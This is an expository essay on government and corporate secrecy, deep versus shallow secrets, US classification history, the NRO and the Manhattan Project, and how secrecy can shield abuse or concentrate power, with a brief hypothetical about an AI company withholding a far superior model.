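# Secret organisations, advanced technology and the concentration of power

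## What a secret organisation is, and the two dangers people see in it

A secret organisation hides its existence, purpose or capabilities from outsiders. Spy agencies and weapons programmes are the usual examples, but a private company that has built a technology and told nobody is also one. Most of these organisations have good reasons for some of their secrecy, but people still worry about them for two reasons, which public argument tends to confuse. Some people fear that insiders will use secrecy to get away with wrongdoing. Others fear that an organisation with sole control of a powerful technology could come to control society.

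### Existence, purpose and capabilities

The US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, hid its existence for 31 years. American satellite reconnaissance began more openly. According to Richelson's *Out of the Black* (2008), President Eisenhower wanted the Air Force's satellite project to stay unclassified except for its technical details and pictures, and the Pentagon's ordinary telephone directory for April 1961 listed the office in charge. The Kennedy administration reversed this policy within months. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and Kennedy and his advisers thought Soviet leaders might feel compelled to attack satellites too if Washington openly admitted to flying them. In September 1961 the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up the NRO to run their satellites jointly. By 1963 the office's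 name was classified Secret and the existence of its programme was classified Top Secret.

The press reported on the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) long before the government acknowledged it. The New York Times mentioned the office in 1971, the Washington Post ran a major article in 1973, and President Carter acknowledged in 1978 that the United States had reconnaissance satellites. Carter's intelligence chief, Stansfield Turner, concluded that the NRO's existence no longer met the test for classification, but his plan to declassify it lapsed when Carter left office. The government did not disclose the office's existence until 18 September 1992, when it issued the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), a single page with the office's mission, the names of its top three officials and a telephone number. Everything else about the NRO stayed classified, including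 what its satellites could see.

The wartime atomic bomb project hid its purpose even from most of its workers. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, and many of them learned what they had been making from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima.

A famous company can hide its capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI are well known for building AI. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they offer the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

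Hidden capabilities are easy to overlook because nothing about the organisation looks secret. A regulator can visit the offices, read the published safety reports and try the product, and still be judging an older model than the one the company's own staff use.

### The tools of secrecy

Governments keep secrets mainly by classification, in which an official formally marks information as secret and the law punishes people who disclose it. In the United States the rules come almost entirely from the president. Under Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official with the proper authority may classify information if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories (such as military plans, intelligence methods and weapons of mass destruction), and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe.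 Information is marked Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The official must also give a reason and set a date or event for the classification to end, normally within 25 years.

A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. They must have a security clearance, which is an agency's finding, after a background investigation, that they are trustworthy enough. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement, a promise to keep what they learn to themselves. And they must have a "need to know", meaning that a lawful government task requires them to have that particular information, so even a Top Secret clearance does not give its holder access to all Top Secret information.

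A very large number of people hold security clearances. Hathaway (2021), in *Secrecy's End*, counts 4,243,937 Americans with clearances in 2019, including 1,384,060 at the Top Secret level. The government monitors the clearance system less reliably than those exact figures suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked 305 of the statistics that officials use to oversee clearances at seven agencies and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

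Compartmentation goes a step beyond need to know. Managers divide a secret into parts and let each insider learn only the part their work requires. General Leslie Groves ran the bomb project this way, and the Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about all of it. The modern American version is the special access program, which limits access more tightly than the classification level alone would. Only a few senior officials may create one, and only after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional. The order also provides for an outside watchdog, the Information Security Oversight Office, to look into these programs, but for the most sensitive ones the head of the agency may limit the office's access to its director.

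Dividing knowledge up also causes problems for the people at the top. In 1995 senators wanted to know how much money the NRO had received and not yet spent. The first estimate was $1.7 billion, and a later one was $3.7 billion. Berkowitz (2011), in *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years*, attributes the confusion to the separate secret budgeting systems the office had inherited from the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy, and to the small number of people with the authority to collect all the figures. Berkowitz was writing for the NRO's own history centre, which had an interest in an innocent explanation, but even this explanation means that the office could not readily account for its own money.

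An official who leaks classified information can lose a clearance or a job, face a civil suit, or go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, a law almost two decades older than the classification system it now enforces. Hathaway, a law professor who held a Top Secret clearance as a Pentagon lawyer, found that no court hearing an Espionage Act case had examined whether a classification marking was justified. Hathaway also argues that nearly all the incentives push officials to classify more, and at higher levels. J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office, told Congress in 2004 that more than half of classified information should not be classified. Michael Hayden, who ran both the CIA and the National Security Agency, recalled a Top Secret email that wished him a merry Christmas. Classified documents may be dangerous or incriminating, but quite often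 they are neither, so a secrecy marking is poor evidence of what a document contains.

Companies cannot classify information, so they rely on trade secret law and contracts. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who works it out independently. A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee or business partner promises not to disclose what they learn. These tools can work very well, and Hathaway gives the formula for Coca-Cola as an example. A government official who classifies information has to name a category of harm and a date of release, whereas a company does not have to justify a trade secret to anyone in advance and may keep it for as long as it can.

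### The two claims

People worry that secrecy shields abuse inside an institution, and that sole control of an advanced technology lets an institution dominate the society outside it.

Abuse here means that people inside an institution use its powers to harm others or benefit themselves, in breach of the law or of the duties that came with those powers. An honest mistake is not abuse, but hiding one may be. Obama's order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. An official who classifies an honest mistake to escape blame has therefore misused the power to classify.

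Power is concentrated when a few people can impose decisions on a society and no one else can check or reverse those decisions. A president who commands an army and a company that sells most of the world's computer chips both have enormous power, but neither meets this definition while courts, legislatures, voters or competitors can still undo what they decide. The definition doesn't require secrecy, since a few people could hold such power openly.

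Neither claim is an objection to ordinary confidentiality. Hospitals keep patients' records private, firms keep quiet about next year's product, and police forces protect the names of informants. These secrets protect somebody's legitimate interest, and a court or an inspector with good reason can usually see them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated American radiation research on people during the Cold War, offered a useful test for acceptable secrecy. Since a government must keep some secrets, the committee wrote, its secrecy should be judged by whether the rules were clear and known to all, whether they were reasonable, and whether officials followed them.

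The claims also differ from conspiracy theories, although they can sound alike. Conspiracy theorists start by naming the plotters, and they tend to count missing evidence as proof of a good cover-up. The two claims are about what secrecy and sole control make possible, and historical evidence could show that either is wrong or exaggerated. The NRO's headquarters illustrates the difference. In August 1994 senators announced that the NRO had nearly finished a million-square-foot complex near Washington, disguised as offices for the defence contractor Rockwell. In the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators*, Dennis DeConcini, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NRO was proud of having found a way to "hide an elephant on a football field."

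Leaders of the House Intelligence Committee said that the NRO had briefed them properly, and Berkowitz reports that a joint review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress. The reviewers did find that the NRO had broken budgeting guidelines and had left the building's cost inside its general operating budget, where outsiders could not see the total. The Defense Department and the CIA were the NRO's parent bodies, which is some reason to doubt their conclusion about its intentions. If they were right, though, secrecy had weakened a democratic check without anyone plotting to weaken it, and that problem is probably more common than conspiracy.

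Secrecy can allow abuse to flourish even in an institution that dominates nobody. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme after the war, said publicly that it kept science secret only for national security. ACHRE found that the commission was also withholding information about radiation experiments on human beings to avoid bad publicity and legal liability, and that classification guidelines of the period required officials to protect the government's "prestige". The commission did control the material for nuclear weapons, but this abuse did not depend on that, and a hospital could have hidden an experiment for the same reasons. The concealment protected the commission from lawsuits and bad press but gave it no hold over American society. Much of it did not involve classification. After about 1950 the government typically left such research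 unclassified, and researchers published some of it in medical journals, but important facts still did not reach the public.

The reverse case is domination without hidden abuse, which is easy to imagine but hard to find in practice. Suppose an AI company announces that it has a model far beyond anyone else's, publishes honest test results, breaks no law, and declines to share the model. If the model allowed the company to outcompete every other firm and outmanoeuvre every government that tried to regulate it, its directors could impose their decisions on everybody else while keeping only the model's weights secret. One partial historical parallel is the European conquest of African peoples in the late nineteenth century. The designs of the European armies' machine guns were no secret, but the peoples they conquered still could not counter them. The parallel is only partial because parliaments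 in Europe could overrule the generals.

Each danger can make the other worse. An organisation that conceals a new capability gains time, because rivals do not hurry to match what they have not heard of and legislators do not write laws about it. Sole control gives insiders more power to misuse, and it makes misuse harder to catch because outsiders depend on those insiders to understand the technology. The atomic bomb project was partly like this. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an overwhelming advantage of secrecy was that Groves could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics, knowing that the money would come as long as the White House backed him. Groves used that freedom to build a weapon for an elected government at war, but just as few people could have stopped an organisation with the same freedom and other aims.

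## When people do not know that a secret exists

A secret is shallow if outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they do not know that it exists. The formula for Coca-Cola is a shallow secret. Everybody knows that the company has one, and anybody who minds can complain, try to work it out or drink something else. The National Reconnaissance Office was a deep secret to nearly all Americans until newspapers began to mention it in the 1970s, so they could not have asked what it was doing.

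David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) traces the distinction to the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, whose book *Legal Secrets* (1988) dealt with contracts and other disputes between private parties. Suppose a manager holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. If the employee hears about the meeting, she can ask what happened or start looking for another job, but if she doesn't, she has no reason to do either. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should forbid them unless the keeper has a compelling reason. Pozen points out that some deep secrets, such as a surprise birthday party, are not sinister.

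The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the idea to governments in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Citizens who know that officials are withholding information can at least challenge the officials and demand it. With a deep secret, Gutmann and Thompson wrote, citizens are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers."

### Four dimensions of depth

These earlier writers pictured one party keeping a secret from another. Pozen objects that a government contains many people with different jobs and loyalties, so one office may know all about a programme while another has only heard its name and everyone else has heard nothing. Pozen therefore treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, judged by how many people know that officials are hiding something, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out. Pozen's running example is an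 imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister.

The number of people who know a secret matters because each of them might leak it, and because people who each know a little can pool what they know. Who they are can matter just as much. CIA officers tend to share a background and a habit of silence. If the agency tells even a few Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, about an assassination plot, they may well point out that it is illegal and try to stop it. The plotters then have to answer people with reason to object, even though the public still knows nothing.

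A secret also becomes shallower as outsiders learn its rough outline and how they might find out more. Published rules help them do this, because an American who has never seen a classified document can still read the order that governs classification. Depth also depends on whether people learn the secret while they can still change the decision. If the public learned of an assassination plot the day after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret.

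Pozen calls a government secret deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody else can learn of it, check it or influence what the group does with it. A programme that the executive reveals to Congress and the courts but not to the public is somewhere between deep and shallow.

### Why depth matters

People can respond to a shallow secret by demanding an answer, searching for one, or voting against those who refuse to give it, but they can do none of this about a deep secret because they do not know it exists. Pozen uses this difference to make arguments about consequences, democracy and the American constitution.

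Secrecy has benefits as well as harms. It keeps plans and weaknesses from enemies, lets officials speak frankly and protects personal records. Pozen argues that most of these benefits need only shallow secrecy. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss their cases in private, but the justices still seem to reason together well enough because outsiders don't hear what they say. People who want the state to guard their personal data usually also want to know what it collects and under which rules.

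Deep secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders who have never heard of a policy cannot warn policymakers of a mistake, and a small group that listens only to itself is prone to groupthink. Deep secrets may even be more likely to leak. An official who dislikes a deep secret can argue about it with fewer colleagues than if it were shallow, and may have nobody to turn to but a journalist. Pozen thinks this explains why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned the New York Times about a surveillance programme of the George W. Bush administration.

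Pozen has no measurements to support these reasons for expecting bad results. Good measurements would be hard to get, because researchers can study only the deep secrets that have come out and cannot tell how those compare with the rest. Pozen also accepts some exceptions. The CIA plotters would gain nothing from a public warning. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, might be right to say nothing for a while about an unfamiliar virus if the news would cause panic and the virus turned out to be harmless. But the agency's experts, who may know more about the virus than anyone else, have no special skill in weighing panic against people's chance to protect themselves, and if they stay silent they make that choice for everyone.

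The democratic argument depends on consent. Voters can sensibly let officials keep certain kinds of secret, such as the names of undercover agents, and judge the results later. Pozen doubts that they can consent to actions they will never have any idea about, and compares such a vote to a vote to give up voting. An official who feels sure that the public would approve of a deep secret has no good way to check without telling people. The only defence left is that officials must sometimes break democratic rules to keep a democracy safe. Pozen grants that such necessity may occasionally make a deep secret the lesser evil.

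The constitutional argument applies only to the United States. The Constitution mentions secrecy once, when it requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings but lets it leave out parts that it wants to keep secret. Members of both parties can still see those parts, so this is shallow secrecy. Pozen's stronger argument is based on the division of powers. Congress cannot fund, regulate or investigate a programme it has never heard of, and no judge can hear a case about it. Pozen also cites two laws that Congress passed or strengthened in the 1970s, after a series of government abuses. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required officials to get a warrant from a special court before spying on people in the United States, so that at least one outside body knew. The Freedom of Information Act lets almost anyone request government records, but the requester has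 to describe them, so an agency can legally avoid releasing records by making sure that nobody knows enough to ask for them.

This argument is more about what American law ought to recognise than what it does recognise. Since the 1920s, the Supreme Court has upheld a very broad congressional power to investigate the executive, but, as Pozen concedes, it has never mentioned the difference between deep and shallow secrets. Pozen also allows that a president may have a right, and even a duty, to keep a deep secret that could reasonably be expected to save the nation. But the president alone would decide when a secret met that standard. Pozen would allow the exception only in emergencies and only temporarily.

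### The atomic bomb project

How deep a secret the wartime bomb project was depends on how the secret is defined. Pozen notes that everyone in a country at war expected the government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone except experts could have expected a nuclear one. This discussion takes the secret to be that the United States was building an atomic bomb.

Few people knew that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb, but a great many knew that the government was hiding something. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee in charge of the early work adopted code words in December 1941, writing "copper" for plutonium and "magnesium" for one form of uranium. Later, the project's huge workforce knew that there was something to hide. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that security officers opened more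 than 1,500 leak investigations. *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, describes a contractor who left a classified file at a train station. Judged only by how many people knew that a secret existed, the project was only a moderately deep secret.

But the insiders were a narrow range of people. Nearly all of them worked for the Army, its contractors or its laboratories, under General Groves. A War Department memorandum by Patterson (1945) records that the Speaker of the House and other leaders had heard about the project "a year or so ago", or about 1944. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a reporter who traced the money says that only seven or eight members of Congress knew, and that congressional leaders secretly got $800 million through. Modern presidents sometimes reveal a covert operation only to the congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight.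 Pozen counts such an operation as deep if the rest of Congress knows nothing and the eight cannot really challenge it. The wartime leaders could in principle have refused the money, but they probably could not judge the science for themselves, and they would have had to defy the president during a war. The project therefore still looks deep on this dimension.

Some other members of Congress knew a little. Patterson wrote that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" in secret sessions of a House subcommittee, and that members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. This need not contradict the figure of seven or eight, since a member could know that the Army was spending a fortune on enormous plants without knowing what the plants were for. Many of the workers also knew that the project was secret, but did not know that it was making a bomb until the news of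 Hiroshima.

The project's secrecy looks even deeper given how late people learned of it. The congressional leaders found out roughly two years after the code words came in. Harry Truman, who became president on 12 April 1945, was first fully briefed about two weeks later. The briefing drew on Groves (1945), *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, which estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The public found out on 6 August, after the first bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and so had no say in whether to build it or use it.

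In 1941, within days of Britain's secret decision to begin bomb research, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The Speaker of the House did not learn of the American project until at least two years later. Jill Gibson, writing for the Los Alamos laboratory, names four spies who worked there: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the Army technician Oscar Seborer. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's own historians believed in 1944 that security officers had prevented any substantial espionage. The Soviet Union tested a bomb much like the American one on 29 August 1949. Seborer's spying did not become public until 2019.

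The secrecy still achieved its main goal of keeping the bomb programme from Germany and Japan, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Telling all of Congress might have put that at risk, though it would have made little difference to Fuchs, who was already inside the project. But a foreign dictatorship knew about the project sooner, and in more detail, than nearly all of the elected representatives who were funding it. According to FAS, the bomb project set the pattern for Cold War secrecy, including compartmentation, hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

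### When secrecy can be legitimate

If some secrets are acceptable and others are not, people need a way to tell them apart without seeing what is in them. Immanuel Kant proposed one in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the actor could not announce the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. The large state cannot announce this plan, because the small states would unite against it. Deep secrets look wrong almost by definition under this publicity principle, since officials usually hide a policy's existence because even a vague announcement would defeat it.

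But Kant's principle rules out too much or too little, depending on how one words the policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. The police cannot announce the date, yet nobody thinks the raid is unjust. A defender of Kant can answer that the police could announce a general policy of keeping the dates of raids secret. However, wrongdoers can also use general wording, by describing what they do as "protecting national security", and Kant gave no rule for how general the wording should be.

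A worse problem is that the stronger a ruler is, the more policies the ruler can announce without defeating them. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible force could openly threaten rebels with death, because the announcement would not weaken the threat. An organisation that nobody could resist might publish its plans in full and still carry them out. Kant did say that his principle could only identify wrongs, so passing it does not make a policy right, but it still offers few grounds for objecting to open domination. The philosopher David Luban suggested amending the principle so that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if people would have good moral grounds for the resistance that defeats the policy. That seems right, but whether a policy is judged unjust then depends mostly on those moral grounds.

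The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view from Kant, arguing in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that secrecy can sometimes make an action right that would be wrong in the open. He thought a justified lie may do no harm as long as people in general still believe that lying is wrong. He added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret, which would make part of morality a deep secret kept by an enlightened few.

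In his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*, Dennis Thompson tried to reconcile secrecy with democracy. Citizens are supposed to authorise what officials do and hold them to account for it, but some policies would be useless if the public debated them in detail first. Thompson argued that citizens can debate and approve the secrecy instead. Officials would admit that they keep secrets in a certain area, give their general reasons and publish the procedure they follow. Thompson called this second-order publicity. It is the same as second-order disclosure, in which people learn that a secret exists and what rules govern it, but not what it contains. Pozen's proposals for reform rely heavily on it.

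People can approve a policy of secrecy without approving what officials then do under it. Thompson admitted that people who judge a policy in general terms often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. The American radiation experiments on human subjects are an example. Gutmann and Thompson class the wartime experiments as deep secrets, although the public knew that the government was keeping military secrets. Pozen defends the label, arguing that nothing about ordinary wartime secrecy would have led people to expect such experiments. Second-order disclosure therefore helps only as far as people can guess what sort of thing the rules will cover. Thompson also conceded that even a general announcement would defeat some policies, and these are the ones officials are most likely to want to keep as deep secrets.

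The philosopher Sissela Bok was more doubtful that any general formula would do, and offered no single test for telling good secrets from bad. In *Secrets*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1982), Bok wrote that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice." It guards intimacy and creative work, but it also tends to spread and to invite abuse. People who decide in private can think more freely, but they also escape questions that might have shown them they were wrong. Bok did hold that the general rules governing official secrecy could always be public.

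Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, agreed about the rules but complained that Bok never explained who should make things known, or how. He argued that a right to know is worth little if the press presents the facts in fragments that nobody can understand. Bok's insight raises another difficulty, because without a fixed test somebody has to weigh each case. When the secret is deep, only the people keeping it can do that, and secrecy may already have damaged their judgment.

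*Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska 2018) makes a bolder case for state secrecy. The philosopher Christopher Kutz had argued that citizens cannot authorise what they know nothing about. Mokrosinska replies that citizens in a democracy authorise a procedure for making decisions, not each policy, and that the results bind them whatever the content. A tax law, for example, binds people who have never read it. Since a decision's authority does not come from its content, citizens' ignorance of the content cannot remove that authority. On this view, officials who make a secret decision by the proper procedure and within the proper limits are using democratic authority in the ordinary way. *State Secrecy and Democracy* (Mokrosinska 2023) contrasts this with the view that secrecy is a justified suspension of democracy.

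Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrets, which citizens know exist. When officials openly mark a file as classified, they tell citizens to leave it alone, and citizens can obey or object. When a secret is deep, citizens don't know it exists, so they have no instruction to obey or object to and cannot hold officials to account. Mokrosinska therefore considers the bomb project undemocratic, even if the need to save a democracy justified it. Similarly, breaking into a stranger's car to take an accident victim to hospital may be right, but it is still a break-in.

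This defence does not cover private companies, because it starts from the authority of a democratic state. Mokrosinska concedes that private groups may have a right to privacy, which governments lack because they are accountable to their citizens. That right is easy to accept for a firm with a soft-drink recipe, but it would be much harder to accept for one that could impose its decisions on a whole society.

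Mokrosinska's argument has a weak point even for governments and shallow secrets, because a secret policy has authority only if officials stay within the limits that citizens have set, and citizens cannot see whether they do. Officials can release old files, but usually too late to put anything right. Committees of legislators or judges can look sooner, but they usually depend on the secret-keepers for information, and they also work in secret. Mokrosinska acknowledges both problems, and suggests putting opposition politicians on the committees and giving the committees more power to demand documents.

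## How security rules come to protect wrongdoing

Suppose a senior official at a spy agency wants to know what a newspaper columnist is about to write, and orders staff to tap the columnist's telephone without a warrant. In an ordinary organisation the official would have to get past colleagues, lawyers, auditors, reporters and perhaps a judge. Any one of them might do nothing, but the official could hardly count on all of them to do nothing. Security rules remove many of these checks, though most of the rules exist for good reasons.

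### From the order to the archive

Security rules can protect wrongdoing by letting officials decide who knows about it. Goitein (2023), who works on national security law at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told a Senate committee that officials who expect their colleagues to object are drawn to tightly restricted classification. Goitein quoted a former CIA officer who described moving an operation into a restricted channel that its critics cannot access as a "tried-and-true" tactic. An official can therefore exclude the agency lawyer most likely to complain without lying to anyone. Legislators may not be told either. *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2013) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who said after 12 years on the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had several times learned of serious government wrongdoing only from the press.

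Compartmentation keeps people who take part in wrongdoing from understanding what they are doing. For example, the technician who installs a wiretap is told that the line belongs to a foreign agent, the typist gets recordings labelled with a number instead of a name, and the accountant sees a code word and a sum of money. The 9/11 Commission found that excessive compartmentation had made it harder for agencies to connect clues about the 9/11 plot, even though those agencies were looking for plots. A typist with no reason to suspect a crime is much less likely than they were to look for the missing information. Senior officials can also lose track of secret programs. According to Goitein, the Pentagon's list of code names for special access programs once ran to 300 pages, and James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, remarked that only God could see all of them.

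Secrecy also keeps out outside experts. A professor of surveillance law could probably see within minutes that the wiretap was illegal, but isn't allowed to read the file. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, points out that people who close a discussion to outsiders gain power but lose the outsiders' expertise. The official may even have a legal opinion that approves the wiretap, written in secret by a lawyer who heard only one side. That opinion will go unchallenged because no one else has read it.

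If the typist recognises the columnist's voice anyway, they can become a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. They can do this lawfully by, for example, complaining to the agency's inspector general (its in-house watchdog) or to a congressional intelligence committee. Going to a newspaper is much riskier, because prosecutors can bring criminal charges and the agency can withdraw the typist's clearance, which usually ends a career in this line of work. Prosecutors never charged Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who told the New York Times about warrantless surveillance. But Eddington (2023), a former CIA employee at the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that Tamm lived under the threat of prison for years and nearly lost his law licence. The government did charge Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, whom Eddington also counts as whistleblowers.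 Not everyone accepts that label, because both released a great deal besides evidence of wrongdoing, but their treatment may still deter an insider with a much narrower complaint.

Investigators may also try to find the typist through the reporter. A federal appeals court recently limited this, according to Tameez (2026), in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*. The judge wrote that the press often exposes matters the government would like to hide, either to avoid embarrassment or simply because it doesn't want anyone to examine what it does.

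An internal complaint can lead officials to tighten secrecy. Goitein describes how, in July 2019, a national security aide raised concerns with a White House lawyer about a telephone call in which President Trump appeared to make aid to Ukraine conditional on an investigation of his rival Joe Biden. The lawyer ordered staff to move the transcript to a highly classified server that few people could access. The call still became public about two months later, after another official filed a formal whistleblower complaint, so lawful complaints do sometimes work.

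The columnist cannot sue over a wiretap she does not know about. If she suspects one, the agency has the evidence she needs. She can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Aftergood found that judges in such cases almost never overrule a decision to classify. If she sues for damages, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on grounds of national security and can end the case.

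She may then have to wait for the archives to open. Under Obama's order, officials must declassify most documents automatically after 25 years, but Goitein says that agencies insist on reviewing them first and have built up a huge backlog. Requesting files doesn't necessarily speed up their release. Eddington's institute asked the FBI for its files on VULGAR BETRAYAL, a Clinton-era investigation of Arab and Muslim Americans in the Chicago area. The bureau had nearly 1.3 million pages and would release no more than 500 a month, so releasing them all would have taken about 215 years. Files can also stay closed for reasons other than classification. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* describes an appeals court ruling that let the National Security Agency withhold an almost sixty-year-old report on the USS Liberty, an American spy ship that Israeli forces attacked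 in 1967.

In 2005 CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes of prisoners held in a secret jail, including recordings of harsh interrogations. Five years later a special prosecutor decided not to charge anyone for destroying them. The duty to keep records is also in dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that appeals judges have pressed a Trump administration lawyer about the White House's attempt to do away with the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official papers public property.

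### Cover-up and drift

The official in this example knows that the wiretap is illegal and uses the rules to hide it. Real officials have done much the same. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephone and classified information about the wiretap as Top Secret. Goitein notes that the wiretap's sole purpose was to find details of King's personal life that could, in the bureau's words, "completely discredit" him. In another documented cover-up, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that papers on radiation experiments be classified.

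Even honest officials classify far too much, because the rules are vague and officials get into trouble only for disclosing information. Excessive secrecy can therefore build up gradually without anyone intending a cover-up.

Obama's order defines "national security" as the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, and damage to it as harm. Aftergood contrasts this with Richard Nixon's 1972 order, which gave examples of the damage that would justify a Top Secret marking, such as armed hostilities against the United States or its allies. Obama's wording could cover almost any document about foreign affairs, since almost any might do some harm to somebody, whereas very few could start a war. A 2008 study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found no common understanding of what the classification levels meant. *If in Doubt, Classify* (Aftergood, 2008) notes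 that the office withheld the study from the public.

Most classification is derivative, meaning that people who use already classified information in a new document must copy the marking across. In 2017 officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones. In theory the people copying the markings have no discretion, but they work from more than 2,000 guides, many of them hundreds of pages long. Under one State Department guide, staff were to classify information about certain international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions". The figures stop in 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office gave up publishing government-wide totals. The volume of classified material has probably not shrunk since. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (November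 2026) described the Defense Department's volume as growing.

Officials' incentives also favour secrecy. Goitein quotes a House subcommittee's 1958 finding that Defense Department officials faced stern punishment for failing to use a secrecy stamp, but none for misusing it, "even to hide controversy, error, or dishonesty". The 9/11 Commission found much the same imbalance almost half a century later. An official can stamp a document in a second, but deciding to leave it unclassified takes a careful reading and may lead to blame. The results are often silly. The Navy kept a wartime report on shark attacks classified until 1958, although newspapers had covered some of the attacks and the report included a 1916 museum article about sharks near New York. In 2006 an American diplomat classified a description of a typical wedding in Dagestan.

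An agency's interests can also influence a judgment that looks honest. The CIA published the total intelligence budget for 1997 and 1998, then refused to publish the 1999 figure. When Aftergood sued for it, CIA director George Tenet declared under oath that releasing it would damage national security, and the court accepted this. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended publishing the total, arguing that a separate public budget would make the country's intelligence chief less dependent on the Pentagon. Aftergood reports that intelligence leaders, who had been the main opponents of disclosure, then became its most outspoken supporters. Tenet may well have believed what he swore, but the danger was probably never very great if it seemed to disappear as soon as disclosure helped the agency.

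Nobody knows how much needless secrecy is meant to cover something up and how much builds up without that aim, because a classification marking doesn't show the motive behind it. As Nixon's Solicitor General, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that classifiers worry mainly about embarrassing the government. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under Ronald Reagan, attributed as much as 90 per cent of classification to turf wars between agencies. Both men had seen many secrets, but their accounts can't both be right, and neither was based on a count.

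Drift helps wrongdoers even when the people responsible for it are innocent. If officials classify nearly everything, one more secret file attracts no attention, and anyone asked to justify it can say that the office always works this way. Drift and deliberate abuse need different remedies. Clearer rules and regular reviews should reduce drift, but Aftergood concedes that officials who are determined to break the rules will probably find a way, because no reform can force them to act in good faith. Reviews would still help indirectly, since a suspicious secret is easier to notice when there are fewer pointless ones.

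### What access to secrets does to judgment

Secrecy can also change how insiders think. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, described this from his own experience. *Moral Clarity VII* (Wechsler, 2010) quotes his account from a book by the philosopher Susan Neiman. According to Ellsberg, people who gain access to secrets first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having studied a subject for years without knowing such important facts. Once they are used to the access, they begin to see everyone without it as a fool to whom they are obliged to lie. They end up "incapable of learning from most people in the world", however experienced those people are.

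Officials who dismiss a critic by saying "you would agree if you knew what I know" are sometimes right. An insider may know that a treaty partner is cheating or that a source is unreliable. But secret facts don't make anyone a better judge of whether a wiretap needs a warrant, or whether it is wrong to spy on a columnist. Officials who get used to discounting outsiders on matters of fact can easily start to discount them on law and morals too, where outsiders may know more.

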